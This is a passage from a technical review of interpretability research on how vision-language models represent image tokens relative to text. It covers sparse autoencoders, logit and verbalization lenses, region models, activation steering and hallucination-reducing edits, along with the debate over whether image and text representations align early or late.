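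Anthropic researchers later found features with a similar range in text alone. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, described one that responds to eyes in prose, in code for drawings and in faces made of keyboard characters. But the model receives all of these as text tokens, so the finding doesn't show whether image tokens share features with words.

### One-sided concepts in CLIP and its relatives

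Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained autoencoders on both images and text. They used CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2, and took one vector for each whole picture or caption. For each learned concept they computed a modality score:

average activation on images / (average activation on images + average activation on text)

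A concept that responds only to images scores 1, and one that responds only to text scores 0. In all four models, most concepts scored close to 0 or 1, and these accounted for almost all of the total activation. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) calls such a dictionary "split" and points out that a picture and its caption can then have no active features in common, even though the encoders were trained to match them.

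Papadimitriou and colleagues found the connection in pairs of concepts. Their bridge score for an image concept i and a text concept j is

Bᵢⱼ = E[zᵢ(image) · zⱼ(caption)] × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

where z stands for activations on a matching picture and caption. The score is high if the two concepts tend to be active together and also point in similar directions. For example, a visual concept for surfboards had high scores with a whole cluster of related caption concepts.

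For many of the one-sided concepts, when the researchers projected vectors onto the concept's direction and used the result to guess whether each came from an image or a text, their accuracy was often not far above chance. They attribute the apparent one-sidedness to the autoencoder's threshold. Suppose the projections of images and texts both follow bell curves, with the text average one standard deviation higher. The best cutoff identifies the modality correctly only 69% of the time. But if the feature becomes active only at 2.5 standard deviations above the text average, it responds to 0.62% of texts and 0.023% of images. That is about 27 times as often for text, so a nearly neutral direction can look like a text-only concept.

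In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) argue that the threshold is only part of the explanation. They trained separate autoencoders on image and text vectors and, for each of 65 kinds of object, found a feature in each autoencoder that responded to it. The two features' directions had an average cosine of 0.49, or an angle of about 61°. Features from separately trained autoencoders for the same modality lay closer together. The best single entry for both directions would lie halfway between them and miss about 26% of each one's squared length. An autoencoder with enough room will therefore learn two entries, because it is trained to reproduce its input accurately rather than to find shared concepts.

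Part of that angle may come from the modality gap. Lee, Kwon and colleagues prove that a gap implies different concept directions, but they model every vector as a sum of concepts with no constant term, so any constant offset between images and text has to appear in the concept directions.

### Text dictionaries applied to image tokens

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) directly studied a language model's image tokens, which differ from CLIP's final vectors. They joined a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters and trained only a linear map between them. Because Gemma's weights never changed, they could apply Gemma Scope, a published set of autoencoders trained on Gemma's text vectors, to the image tokens at every layer.

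Venhoff and colleagues measured how accurately each layer's autoencoder rebuilt the image tokens, what fraction of its features were active, and whether the features' existing descriptions fitted the picture. For the third measure, they took the three features most active across a picture's image tokens, and GPT-4o judged whether any of their descriptions strongly matched something in the picture. They excluded features active on more than 5% of the pictures. In the early layers, the reconstruction error was high and many features were active. All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26, and the researchers conclude that image tokens become aligned with language features only in the middle to late layers.

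Their label test has an advantage over most others here because the descriptions came from text and could not have been fitted to the pictures. The autoencoders are also better suited to early layers than the logit lens, because each was trained on vectors from its own layer. But the multimodal model was weak, answering 39.6% of the GQA questions correctly, compared with 62.0% for LLaVA-1.5.

An offset between the groups could produce the same early failure even if the content were aligned. In the earlier toy space, "cat" is (1, 0, 3, 0) and the cat patch is (1, 0.2, 0, 3). Suppose a dictionary trained on the three text tokens uses their average as its constant b and has a single feature along the line from "car" to "cat", (1, −1, 0, 0). Both the word and the patch activate this feature, so the dictionary identifies the patch correctly. But the squared error is 0.28 for the word and 14.4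 for the patch, because the dictionary has no entry for the offset that all patches share.

The offset can also keep the right feature from activating. On the toy words, the encoder vector (1, −1, 0.3, 0), applied to each word's deviation from the text average, gives 1.1 for "cat" and negative values for "car" and "ing", which ReLU sets to zero. For the cat patch it gives 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, since the patch lacks the large third coordinate that all words have. Other features may respond to every patch, which would raise the number of active features. Venhoff and colleagues' filter removes such features from the label test, but it can't restore the ones that fail to activate.

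Vector length also matters, because the error measure doesn't divide by it. A vector ten times as long has 100 times the squared error for the same relative mismatch, and image tokens are often much longer than text tokens.

One could easily test for an offset by subtracting the average image token, adding the average text vector and running the same autoencoder again, but Venhoff and colleagues report no such test. To explain the later convergence, the offset would have to shrink by layer 18. This is plausible because image and text vectors drew closer with depth in LLaVA-OneVision.

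Another possible explanation is a mismatch between layers. Krojer and colleagues found that early image tokens in other models resemble text from the middle layers. If the same is true of Gemma, the layer 2 autoencoder is the wrong dictionary for an image token at layer 2, and the layer 12 autoencoder might do better. Venhoff and colleagues used only the autoencoder from the same layer as the image token.

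### Later tests of late alignment

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated the measurements on more models. In Gemma, image tokens again began to fit the text autoencoders in later layers, but in Llama 3.1 8B they never did. Late convergence therefore doesn't occur in all language models that receive images.

They then added the autoencoder's reconstruction error to the projector's training loss. In all the models, the image tokens now fitted the text dictionary from the start, and the share of pictures with matching labels more than tripled on average. Task performance fell slightly in the smallest Gemma model and improved on most benchmarks in Llama. Late alignment is therefore avoidable, but the added loss penalises both an offset and a mismatch in content, so we can't tell from its success which of the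 two was the problem before.

Even when a feature's label names an object in the picture, the feature may be most active on a patch outside that object. Kravets and colleagues tested this by checking whether the most active image token for strongly active features with such labels lay inside the object's box. With the smallest Gemma model, it did so 93% of the time for the encoder DINOv2 but only 20% for CLIP. If the boxes cover about a fifth of the picture on average, randomly chosen patches would do as well as CLIP. In LLaVA-1.5, which also uses CLIP, Neo and colleagues had found that the information the model's answer depends on is concentrated around the object. A feature may therefore respond most strongly in a different place from where that information is.

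Two other results suggest that a constant offset can't explain all of the mismatch. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) took autoencoders trained on Llama 3.1 and trained them further on vectors from LLaVA-MORE, a multimodal model built on Llama 3.1. With this further training, an autoencoder can learn the offset. The versions trained on image tokens still left 3.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 0.5% for those trained on text tokens, even though they were trained on about nine times as many tokens.

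In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5. They subtracted the text vector for one kind of object from the text vector for another and added the difference to the image tokens. The subtraction cancels any offset that text vectors share, but adding the difference changed the model's descriptions no more effectively than adding a random vector. Differences between averaged image tokens did change the descriptions effectively. This suggests that the directions between kinds of object differ between text and images, although the text vectors came from class names processed without a surrounding sentence, which may be a poor source for a direction.

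Rajaram and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a mix of image and text tokens at five layers between 8 and 24. Human raters described each sampled feature's image examples and text examples separately, then decided whether the descriptions matched. The share of features with matching descriptions rose with depth. An autoencoder of this type usually has only one constant b, as in the design that *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) starts from. That constant can't equal both the image average and the text average, so an offset between them can split features by modality here too.

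Researchers have since studied how features affect one another. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used transcoders, a related kind of learned dictionary, to trace circuits from visual features to answers.

### Axes for objects, positions and colours

Kitano and colleagues fitted independent component analysis to image tokens alone, at each layer of Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. The method centres a set of vectors, rescales them so that they vary equally in all directions, and then rotates the axes until the scores along each are as independent as possible of the scores along the others. Centring removes the average image token, so an offset between image and text vectors can't distort the result. Because the analysis uses no text, it doesn't show whether the axes match anything in language.

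The data were 740 photographs, ten for each of 74 kinds of object, and the main analysis used 740 axes. To interpret an axis, the researchers took the 100 image tokens that scored highest on it and looked up which patches they came from. They counted the axis as object-selective if most of those patches showed the same kind of object, and as position-selective if the spread of the patches' coordinates was smaller than the size of one patch.

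Object-selective axes were common in the early layers of all three models and rarer in the middle layers. They became more common again near the final layers in LLaVA and Gemma but stayed rare in Qwen. Position-selective axes became much more common in Qwen's deeper layers but stayed fairly rare in the other two models.

Kitano and colleagues note that the model may still have the information when object axes decline. It may be spread over several axes, none of which passes the test. The early peak they found is still hard to reconcile with the idea that image tokens have no object content until the language model has translated them.

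Fewer photographs are needed to pass the object test than the position test. A large object can cover more than 50 of LLaVA's 576 patches, so the majority that makes an axis object-selective could come from a single photograph. There are as many axes as photographs, so some axes might only identify one photograph. In the position test, a block of 3 by 3 patches contributes at most nine tokens per photograph, so 100 tokens that close together must come from about a dozen photographs or more.

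Position is the clearest case of content that nearest-word methods handle poorly. A vocabulary has words such as "upper" and "left", but no word for a particular square of the grid. The evidence that these methods handle colour poorly is weaker. Kitano and colleagues show examples of colour axes, including two whose top patches are black, but don't count how many there are. Colours also have names, which LatentLens often returned. A colour axis is interesting mainly because it groups patches from different objects by appearance.

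These results don't show that the models use any of the axes. The three models also differ in training, attention patterns and position encoding, so the study can't establish why Qwen has so many position axes.

### Regions that contain both patches and words

A single direction has to describe vectors everywhere in the space. Kachko and colleagues instead divided the space into 8,192 regions at each layer, each with its own few directions. A vector in region k has the form

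x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

where μₖ is the region's centre, Wₖ contains ten directions, z gives the vector's position along them, and ε is bell-shaped noise. Each region is thus a cloud that extends mostly along ten directions. The method, called a mixture of factor analysers, learns all the clouds together and gives each vector a probability of belonging to each of them.

Kachko and colleagues trained the model on roughly equal numbers of image and text tokens from captioned pictures. They called a region mixed if image and text tokens each made up less than 80% of the vectors assigned to it.

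| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0 (layer 8) | 55 (layer 16) | 472 (layer 29) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 464 (layer 9) | 61 (layer 18) | 128 (layer 27) |

Even the highest count is less than 6% of the regions. The researchers link Qwen's early peak to DeepStack, which adds visual vectors at several early layers. DeepStack may be the cause, but the comparison includes only one model of each design, so other differences between the two models could also explain the peak.

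The number of mixed regions depends on where the vectors lie, including any offset between patches and words. In the toy space, "cat" is closer to "car" than to the cat patch, so compact regions would group the two words together. LLaVA's lack of mixed regions at layer 8 therefore shows that patches and words occupy separate places, but their content could still be related. A mixed region also doesn't guarantee a shared meaning. Most of the published examples are convincing, such as the regions for polar bears, rocket launches and bullfighting, but one has a label about the word "so".

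To test whether the regions affect behaviour, Kachko and colleagues moved vectors towards a region's centre:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμₖ

They tried 15 values of α from 0.15 to 0.8 and kept the best for each region. A language model scored the resulting text from 0 to 2 for the intended concept and for fluency, and they took the harmonic mean of the two scores. In layer 8 of LLaVA, moving image tokens towards regions dominated by images gave a median score of 1.31. Adding a direction from an autoencoder trained on images and text gave 0.23, and adding a difference between averages gave 0.09. Forty human raters judged 80 outputs from both models. The median was 1.64 for the regions, 1.43 for naming the concept in the prompt, and about 0.3 for each of the other two methods.

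Moving image tokens towards regions dominated by text worked almost as well, with a score of 1.24. Rajaram and colleagues failed to steer image tokens with text directions, but they used a different intervention. Here, at α = 0.8, the new vector is four-fifths the centre of a text region, so it includes the offset of text vectors as well as the content. The picture in these tests was also plain grey, so there was little image content to interfere. The experiment shows that the model can use text-like vectors at image positions, but not that ordinary image tokens share directions with text.

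Steering through image tokens mostly failed in the late layers of both models. Kachko and colleagues suspect that the text positions have already taken up the visual information by then. LLaVA has its highest count of mixed regions at layer 29, so changing the image tokens does not have the most effect where image and text vectors mix most.

They also tested whether the regions help to match 1,000 kinds of object across three forms: a photograph, a picture of the written name, and the name as text. They represented each item by its region probabilities and its coordinates within the regions. At layer 27 of Qwen, first-match accuracy between photographs and pictures of the names rose from 14.9% with the original vectors to 48.6%. Both forms are pictures, so this match doesn't cross from image tokens to text tokens. Between photographs and text, accuracy at layer 29 of LLaVA rose from 27.1%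 to 34.7%.

The largest improvements came in the middle layers, where in several cases the original vectors gave the right match less than 1% of the time and the region coordinates more than 27%. An offset could explain much of this difference, because it can create hubs, and the region coordinates reduce this effect by subtracting each region's centre. Kachko and colleagues don't report results for the original vectors after centring, which would show how much the regions contribute.

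### Names from a few top examples

All these methods name a unit from a tiny fraction of what activates it. For LLaVA, Kitano and colleagues' 740 pictures produce 426,240 image tokens, so the top 100 are about 0.02% of them. Kachko and colleagues gave a model the 25 examples most likely to belong to each region. A name that fits such examples may be wrong for a typical patch.

The LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raised this problem for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, arguing that most of what activates it has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had themselves reported that its strongest activations were almost all references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges and monuments. A commenter on the post suggested treating a feature as active only above about half its maximum. That would make feature names more accurate but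 leave the weaker activations unexplained.

Selecting which units to test can also make the names look better than they are. For the steering tests, Kachko and colleagues had a model choose 100 regions with concrete labels and reject vague ones such as "various patterns and designs". They filtered the autoencoder's features in the same way, so the comparison between regions and features is fair, but the scores don't describe a typical region. Neurons are a useful baseline because nobody trained them to be easy to name, and Rajaram and colleagues' raters found autoencoder features only slightly more interpretable than LLaVA-NeXT's neurons.

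The number of units affects how specific they are. The Golden Gate Bridge feature came from Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary, while one feature from their smallest covers tourist attractions in general. About 65% of the largest dictionary's features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so more entries don't always mean more detail. Kitano and colleagues repeated their analysis of Qwen with 74 and 265 axes. The percentages changed, but object axes were still more common in early layers and position axes in deeper ones.

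For LLaVA, Kachko and colleagues varied the number of regions from 1,024 to 16,384. Larger regions were more often mixed, but the share of mixed regions rose with depth every time. Median steering scores at layer 16 changed in different directions:

| Regions | Image tokens towards image regions | Text tokens towards text regions | Text tokens towards image regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.24 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
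| 4,096 | 1.20 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 8,192 | 1.26 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| 16,384 | 1.20 | 0.92 | 0.56 |

They varied only the 80% threshold for Qwen, so it's less certain that Qwen's early peak would still appear with a different number of regions.

Even with a fixed number of units, a second training run can produce different ones. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five autoencoders with 4,096 concepts each on the same SigLIP2 vectors and paired the most similar concepts between runs. The average similarity was 0.16 overall, but 0.92 for the 512 most used concepts, which account for about 99% of the total activation. Common concepts such as "red" therefore reappear reliably, while rare ones such as "yaks" may be coherent in one run and missing from the next.

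## Synthesised images and edited activations as tests

A researcher may be able to name an image token correctly from its vector even if the model doesn't use the information that identifies it. Suppose an image token has two coordinates, x and y, and the later layers respond only to their sum. If x is larger than y for every cat and smaller for every car, a probe that computes x − y will tell cats from cars perfectly. But the model will give the same answer for the cat token (3, 1) and the car token (1, 3), because their coordinates have the same sum.

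An intervention tests whether a model uses the information in a vector by changing the vector and checking whether the output changes to match. Rajaram and colleagues used both linear probes and interventions on LLaVA-NeXT. The probes identified 1,000 kinds of object from a picture's average image token about as well as classifiers built on some dedicated vision models. They also steered the model with differences between averaged image tokens. When they moved the representation of a photograph of hay bales towards "pizza", the model described a picnic, still set outdoors.

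The same change had less effect in deeper layers. To find out why, Rajaram and colleagues zeroed all the image tokens at one layer at a time. Zeroing them after layer 12 hardly affected the coherence of the model's descriptions, so they infer that the text positions have collected the image information by then. Coherence is a weak measure, though, since a fluent description of the wrong scene is also coherent.

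Interventions can push a vector to a position that no real picture would reach, so a response shows what the model can do with a direction, which may differ from what it normally does. If the model doesn't respond, the researcher may simply have chosen the wrong layer.

### A picture made from the word "Jupiter"

In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) took a word's hidden vector at a chosen layer and searched for a picture whose image tokens match it at the same layer. Most of their experiments used Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 34 layers.

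For a word such as "Jupiter", they gave the model the word as a user's message and took its vector h(w). From this they subtracted b_text, the average vector of 100 other words, which ranged from "gondola" to "knowledge". On the image side, they subtracted b_image, the average image token of a plain grey picture, from each image token pᵢ:

word: r(w) = h(w) − b_text

picture: r(I) = Σ αᵢ (pᵢ − b_image)

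The weights αᵢ are larger for image tokens that already resemble the word and lie near the middle of the picture, which encourages a single central object. Gradient descent started from a plain grey picture and adjusted it for 600 steps to raise the cosine similarity between r(I) and r(w). Images and text each have their own average subtracted, so a constant offset between them doesn't affect the comparison.

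A high similarity alone would prove little, because a picture of 448 by 448 pixels has about 600,000 adjustable colour values. That is enough to produce an adversarial pattern, a texture that shows nothing recognisable but pushes one particular network's vectors in the desired direction. Wybitul and colleagues made such patterns harder to produce by building the picture as a sum of 23 images at different resolutions, from 8 by 8 pixels up to full size, so that coarse shapes could form as well as fine detail. At every step they also shifted the picture by up to 56 pixels and added random noise, which disrupts patterns that depend on exact pixel values.

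They then showed each picture to GPT-5, which had played no part in making it, and asked ten times for a one-word answer. A different model is unlikely to identify a frog in a pattern that merely exploits a quirk of Gemma. Only some of the questions named the category as a hint ("What animal is in the image?").

The test covered over 100 concepts at seven layers. At layer 1, with a hint, GPT-5 recognised over half of the animals, 70% of the seasons, half of the activities and 30% of the celebrations. The table gives approximate recognition rates for the early layers (1, 5 and 10).

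| Kind of concept | With a hint | Without a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Seasons | 50–75% | Almost none |
| Animals | 40% to just over 50% | 45% at layers 1 and 5 |
| Activities | 40–50% | 15% at layer 1, 30% at layer 10 |
| Emotions | 30–60% | Almost none |
| Objects | 25% | 25% at layers 1 and 5, 40% at layer 10 |
| Cities | 25% | 15% at layers 5 and 10 |
| Famous people, nationalities | Almost none | Almost none |

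The seasons have the highest rate but are the least convincing case. Guessing among four seasons gives the right answer a quarter of the time, and a mostly white or green picture may be enough to suggest one. The animals are much better evidence, because GPT-5 named the right one almost half the time in response to an open question with thousands of possible answers. However, there were only ten animals, and the figures are noisy. In the late layers, GPT-5 recognised 35–40% of the animals without a hint and only 15–25% with one, although a hint should make the task easier.

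A person could not easily identify many of the pictures that GPT-5 recognised. Others contain the concept's written name, which accounts for many of the objects and cities that GPT-5 recognised without a hint. These pictures show that a picture of a word can match the typed word at layer 1, even though the model receives one as patches and the other as text tokens, but they don't show that the word's vector matches what the thing looks like.

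At layers 15 and 20, recognition fell to near zero for almost every category, and it recovered only partly at layers 25 and 30. Wybitul and colleagues found a similar dip in a simpler experiment, which compared the centred vectors for "apple" and "orange" with photographs of both fruits and with white noise. In the early and late layers, each word was closer to pictures of the right fruit than to pictures of the other. Between about layers 15 and 22, both words were closer to the noise than to either fruit. But when they used each picture's best-matching image token instead of the average, the right fruit was the closest match in these layers too, so the content had not disappeared.

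InternVL 3 8B showed no such dip in either experiment, though the researchers used it to make pictures only of animals. The dip may be specific to Gemma. Wybitul and colleagues also stress that their method can show alignment but can't rule it out, because the search may miss a suitable picture. So the near-zero result for famous people doesn't mean that Gemma represents Einstein's face and name in unrelated ways.

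The successes don't show where the match comes from. Gemma 3's encoder is a version of SigLIP, whose training on captions may supply much of the match before the language model processes the image. The successes also don't show whether Gemma uses the match, since the test depended on GPT-5's answers and not on Gemma's.

### Attention heads that read words and name objects

Feucht and colleagues approached the problem by studying the parts of the model that turn image content into words. An attention step has many heads working in parallel. Each head assigns a weight to every earlier position, then applies its own two matrices, W_V and W_O, to the vectors there. W_V extracts part of a vector, and W_O writes the result back to the residual stream. If a head attends only to a vector a, it adds W_O W_V a to the stream.

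*How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (Baek, Chang and colleagues, 2025) had already identified heads that recognise written text in pictures. Feucht and colleagues searched for these heads in four models by printing random English words over photographs and asking the models to transcribe them. Written words are convenient because each has one correct reading, while a picture of a bird could be read as "bird", "animal" or "feathers".

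The researchers scored each head by decoding its output with the unembedding matrix and recording the probability of the printed word. The best-scoring heads were mostly in the late layers. When they replaced the outputs of the top 10% of heads with their average values, the models could no longer transcribe words at all. Doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen late-layer heads impaired transcription less.

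The same heads, which Feucht and colleagues call verbalization heads, can also produce words for things that aren't text. Qwen3-VL-8B produced "feathers" when the researchers forced these heads to attend to a bird's wing, and "branch" when they forced them to attend to a branch. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the two best heads attended to a subtitle when the model was asked for a transcription, and to a cartoon mouse when it was asked which animal was in the picture.

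Some of the verbalization heads may have served a related function before the model could process images. An earlier study of the text-only model underlying Qwen3-VL-2B found 11 heads that pick items out of lists. Six of these are among Qwen3-VL-2B's 45 verbalization heads, compared with about one expected by chance.

It is less clear how much the model depends on these heads for ordinary questions. Disabling them in Qwen3-VL-2B had no effect on yes-or-no or number questions. On other questions, it lowered accuracy only slightly more than disabling random heads did.

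### One matrix that labels image tokens

To label image tokens quickly, Feucht and colleagues added up the matrices of all the verbalization heads:

L = Σ W_O W_V

They multiply any hidden vector a by L and then apply the logit lens:

p(word | a) = softmax(W_U · norm(L a))

where W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's final normalisation step. This is roughly what would happen if all the heads attended to a at once. With this verbalization lens, a patch of cloud in Qwen3-VL-8B reads as "cloud" at layer 0, where image tokens enter the language model. The plain logit lens returns mostly noise there.

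The earlier toy space shows how a matrix can do this. The cat patch was (1, 0.2, 0, 3), and its dot products with "cat", "car" and the fragment "ing" are 1, 0.2 and 3, so "ing" scores highest. A matrix that keeps the first two coordinates and deletes the others turns the patch into (1, 0.2, 0, 0). The dot products are then 1, 0.2 and 0, so "cat" scores highest. The original patch already contained the information needed to match it to "cat", but the large fourth coordinate outweighed it in a direct comparison.

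There is no serious worry that L's correct labels come from fitting, because Feucht and colleagues added up weights that the model already had instead of fitting L to labelled objects. They chose the heads using printed words, so the selection can't have introduced the association between wings and feathers. A fitted matrix with enough freedom, by contrast, could produce correct labels for almost any vectors, just as a probe can separate vectors with random labels.

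They checked the labels on photographs from COCO, a collection with 80 labelled kinds of object, using only the kinds whose names are single text tokens. For each photograph, they took the highest probability that the lens gave to an object's name at any image token. At every layer, that probability almost perfectly separated photographs with the object from those without it. In the Qwen models, the plain logit lens also ranked the photographs better than its tiny probabilities would suggest, so part of its apparent failure in the early layers reflects low confidence rather than missing content.

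The lens was much less successful at locating objects. For the test below, Feucht and colleagues used each image token's highest probability at any layer. Overlap is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover, and precision is averaged over all possible cutoffs.

| Model and measure | Verbalization lens | Logit lens | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, overlap | 0.190 | 0.161 | 0.167 |
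| Qwen3-VL-8B, precision | 0.407 | 0.374 | 0.302 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, overlap | 0.249 | 0.223 | 0.157 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, precision | 0.463 | 0.462 | 0.224 |

Objects cover 15.7% of the image tokens on average, so a method that marked every token would have an overlap of about 0.16. The verbalization lens scores only slightly higher. It can detect that a picture contains an orange as soon as the image tokens enter the model, but the tokens that show this often lie outside the orange. Feucht and colleagues suggest that some tokens store general information about the whole picture.

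The lens beat LatentLens by 40.5 points on LLaVA-NeXT-34B, but the two methods scored about the same on the other three models. The comparison used one patch from each of 100 photographs. Hubs may partly explain the large lead, because Feucht and colleagues did not standardise the vectors, which Krojer and colleagues later did.

### Turning an ant into an iPod

To test whether the models use this content, Feucht and colleagues ran the lens in reverse. For a word with unembedding vector u, they computed the direction

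v = L⁺u

where L⁺ is an approximate inverse of L. An exact inverse would be useless, because L shrinks some directions almost to nothing and inverting it would magnify them enormously. The researchers therefore kept only the strongest directions, which account for 60% of the sum of the squared stretching factors. To replace one object with another, they changed each image token a to

a′ = a − λ v_old + αλ v_new, with λ = (a · v_old) / ‖v_old‖²

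The number λ measures how much of the old object the token contains. It is close to zero for unrelated patches, so those patches hardly change. The factor α sets how strongly the new object is added.

When "ant" was replaced with "iPod", Qwen3-VL-2B described an iPod with the ant's reddish-brown colour resting on a green plant stem. When "tractor" was replaced with "revolver", Qwen3-VL-8B still mentioned the wheels, the licence plate and the driver, and accounted for them by describing a surreal revolver modified to look like a full-sized car.

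The researchers then edited 256 photographs with randomly chosen replacements, and another model rated the resulting descriptions. Directions from the lens replaced objects more effectively than raw unembedding vectors did, and they did little damage to unrelated details or the writing. The edits generally needed an α above 1, perhaps because v_old doesn't capture every trace of the old object. In preliminary tests, an α of 10 also changed unrelated parts of the description, and the full inverse had no effect.

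In one published example, the researchers replaced "hare" with "cucumber", and Qwen3-VL-8B then described a "Snowshoe cucumber (Cucumis sativus)". "Snowshoe" clearly comes from the snowshoe hare, as if the edit had swapped a word in a finished sentence. This could happen because v_new is by design a direction that the verbalization heads turn into the new word. Most of these heads are in late layers, and the researchers edited the image tokens at every layer. The edits show that the model's descriptions depend on these directions, but their whole effect could have occurred late in the model, so they can't show that the early layers use the content that the lens finds at layer 0.

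### Subtracting objects that aren't there

Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, used a simpler edit for a practical purpose. Vision-language models often mention objects that aren't in the picture. To remove such an object, the researchers ran its name through the language model, took the hidden vector t of the name's last token, and changed each image token k to

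k′ = k − α (k · t / ‖t‖²) t

whenever k · t was positive. With α = 1, this removes the part of k that lies along t. The researchers used 1.5 for InstructBLIP, an older adapter-based model, and 3.5 for LLaVA-1.5. A value of 3.5 goes well past removal, since it turns a component of 1 into −2.5.

When Jiang and colleagues edited out one object at a time, 83% of the invented objects disappeared from InstructBLIP's captions and 86% from LLaVA's, compared with only 16% and 7% of the real ones. They conclude that invented objects are more weakly present in the image tokens than real ones. They also removed all the invented objects in a picture together, or all the real ones, and counted the objects mentioned in 5,000 captions.

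| Edit | InstructBLIP, invented | InstructBLIP, real | LLaVA-1.5, invented | LLaVA-1.5, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,545 | 14,178 | 4,372 | 15,053 |
| Invented objects removed | 2,672 | 14,189 | 3,348 | 15,061 |
| Real objects removed | 5,078 | 13,864 | 4,583 | 14,826 |

For LLaVA, the edit removed 73% of the invented objects, but their total number fell by only 23%. If both figures count the same objects, about two thirds of the invented objects in the edited captions were new. In one published example, the edited caption of a picnic scene mentioned several backpacks instead of a parked car.

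These edits relied on human labels to identify invented objects. In a more realistic test on 500 photographs, Jiang and colleagues used the logit lens instead. They treated an object as invented if its name never reached a probability of 0.2 in InstructBLIP, or 0.1 in LLaVA, at any image token or layer. The number of invented objects fell by 25.7% in InstructBLIP, from 564 to 419, and by 23.8% in LLaVA, from 583 to 444. The best alternative method, OPERA, which penalises certain choices while the model writes, left 472 and 462.

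The experiments lack a comparison with random directions. If invented objects are only weakly supported, almost any change to the activations might remove them. The last row of the table is some evidence against this explanation, because subtracting the directions of real objects made invented objects more common.

Jiang and colleagues' edit also worked on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT, where it lowered the share of captions with an invented object from 23.8% to 17.2%. Rajaram and colleagues, however, found that text-derived directions steered LLaVA-NeXT no better than random ones. Their task was harder, because they tried to replace a plainly visible object, while Jiang and colleagues mostly removed faint traces of objects that weren't there. A text direction that overlaps only slightly with the image direction may be enough to remove such traces but not to replace a visible object.

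The best layer to edit also differed between models. It was layer 1 in InstructBLIP, with a text vector from layer 2, and layer 19 in LLaVA-1.5, with a text vector from layer 21. In InstructBLIP, most other combinations of layers also removed real objects.

### Whether alignment comes early or late

"Alignment" can mean that a researcher can extract an object's identity from the image tokens, that the identity lies along the same directions as it does in text, or that the model's layers use it as they would use a word. Much of the disagreement comes from treating evidence about one of these claims as evidence about another.

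The evidence for late alignment comes largely from direct comparisons. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) gave LLaVA pictures of a single plain colour. In the intermediate layers, the text token closest to a patch was the colour's name at most slightly over 20% of the time. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) compared each image token with the text tokens of a written prompt containing the same information. The highest cosine similarity rose only slowly with depth in Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B.

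*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) trained linear probes on Gemma-3-12B to tell 50 kinds of object apart, and the probes were accurate from the early layers on. In the same model, raw cosine similarity shows a match between images and words only in late layers. Both results make sense if the content is present from the start but an offset, or a difference in coordinates, hides it from a direct comparison. This could also explain why the logit lens and dictionaries trained on text fail in early layers.

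Nikankin and colleagues also edited the model's activations. They ran a picture through the model, copied the vectors of its image tokens from a layer in the second half, and inserted them at a layer in the first half during a second run. This raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on average over five tasks and closed about 32% of the accuracy gap between pictures and equivalent text. They argue that the later vectors help because they are more like text vectors.

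The copied vectors have also passed through some layers twice, so the extra computation might explain the gain. As a control, the researchers did the same with text prompts, where the gain was smaller in 79% of cases. But the models already did better on text, so they had less room to improve. The gains also varied widely around the average. Pixtral's improvement of 17.8 points at judging the mood of a scene makes up about a quarter of the total, while the gains on questions about facts ranged from 0.3 to 2.4 points.

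Late recognition seems to do the most harm to factual recall. When a text model is asked which country the Perito Moreno Glacier is in, it retrieves facts about the glacier in its early feed-forward steps, at the positions of the name. Venhoff and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 and a related model, LLaVA-MORE, don't use these steps when the glacier appears in a picture. The probes for objects also did poorly in these models until the middle-to-late layers. By the time such a model has recognised the glacier, it has passed the layers that would have supplied "Argentina".

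To test this explanation, the researchers took the early feed-forward outputs that the text model computes for the name and inserted them into the multimodal model. On questions that only the text model had answered correctly, this recovered 35% of the lost accuracy on average, compared with 16% when they inserted the outputs at random positions. Copying late image tokens back to earlier layers, as Nikankin and colleagues had done, recovered only 13%. The missing early steps therefore account for part of the loss, but most of it remains unexplained.

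The poor results from probes at early layers of the LLaVA models are harder to interpret, because Rajaram and colleagues' probes worked throughout LLaVA-NeXT, a close relative, when they read the average of all image tokens. A probe's success may therefore depend on details such as which positions it reads. Even if a trained probe can extract the glacier's identity at layer 2, the model will still fail to retrieve the country if the identity is in a form that the feed-forward steps can't use.

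Shanbhag and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of a vector's form in PaliGemma. For each of eight meaningful words from a caption, they replaced the most similar image token at the input with the word's vector. Attention to these positions rose in early, middle and late layers. They argue that the content stayed the same, so the model must have responded to the change from image to text. But they chose the pairs by raw cosine similarity, which can match a word with an unrelated patch, so the content may have changed too.

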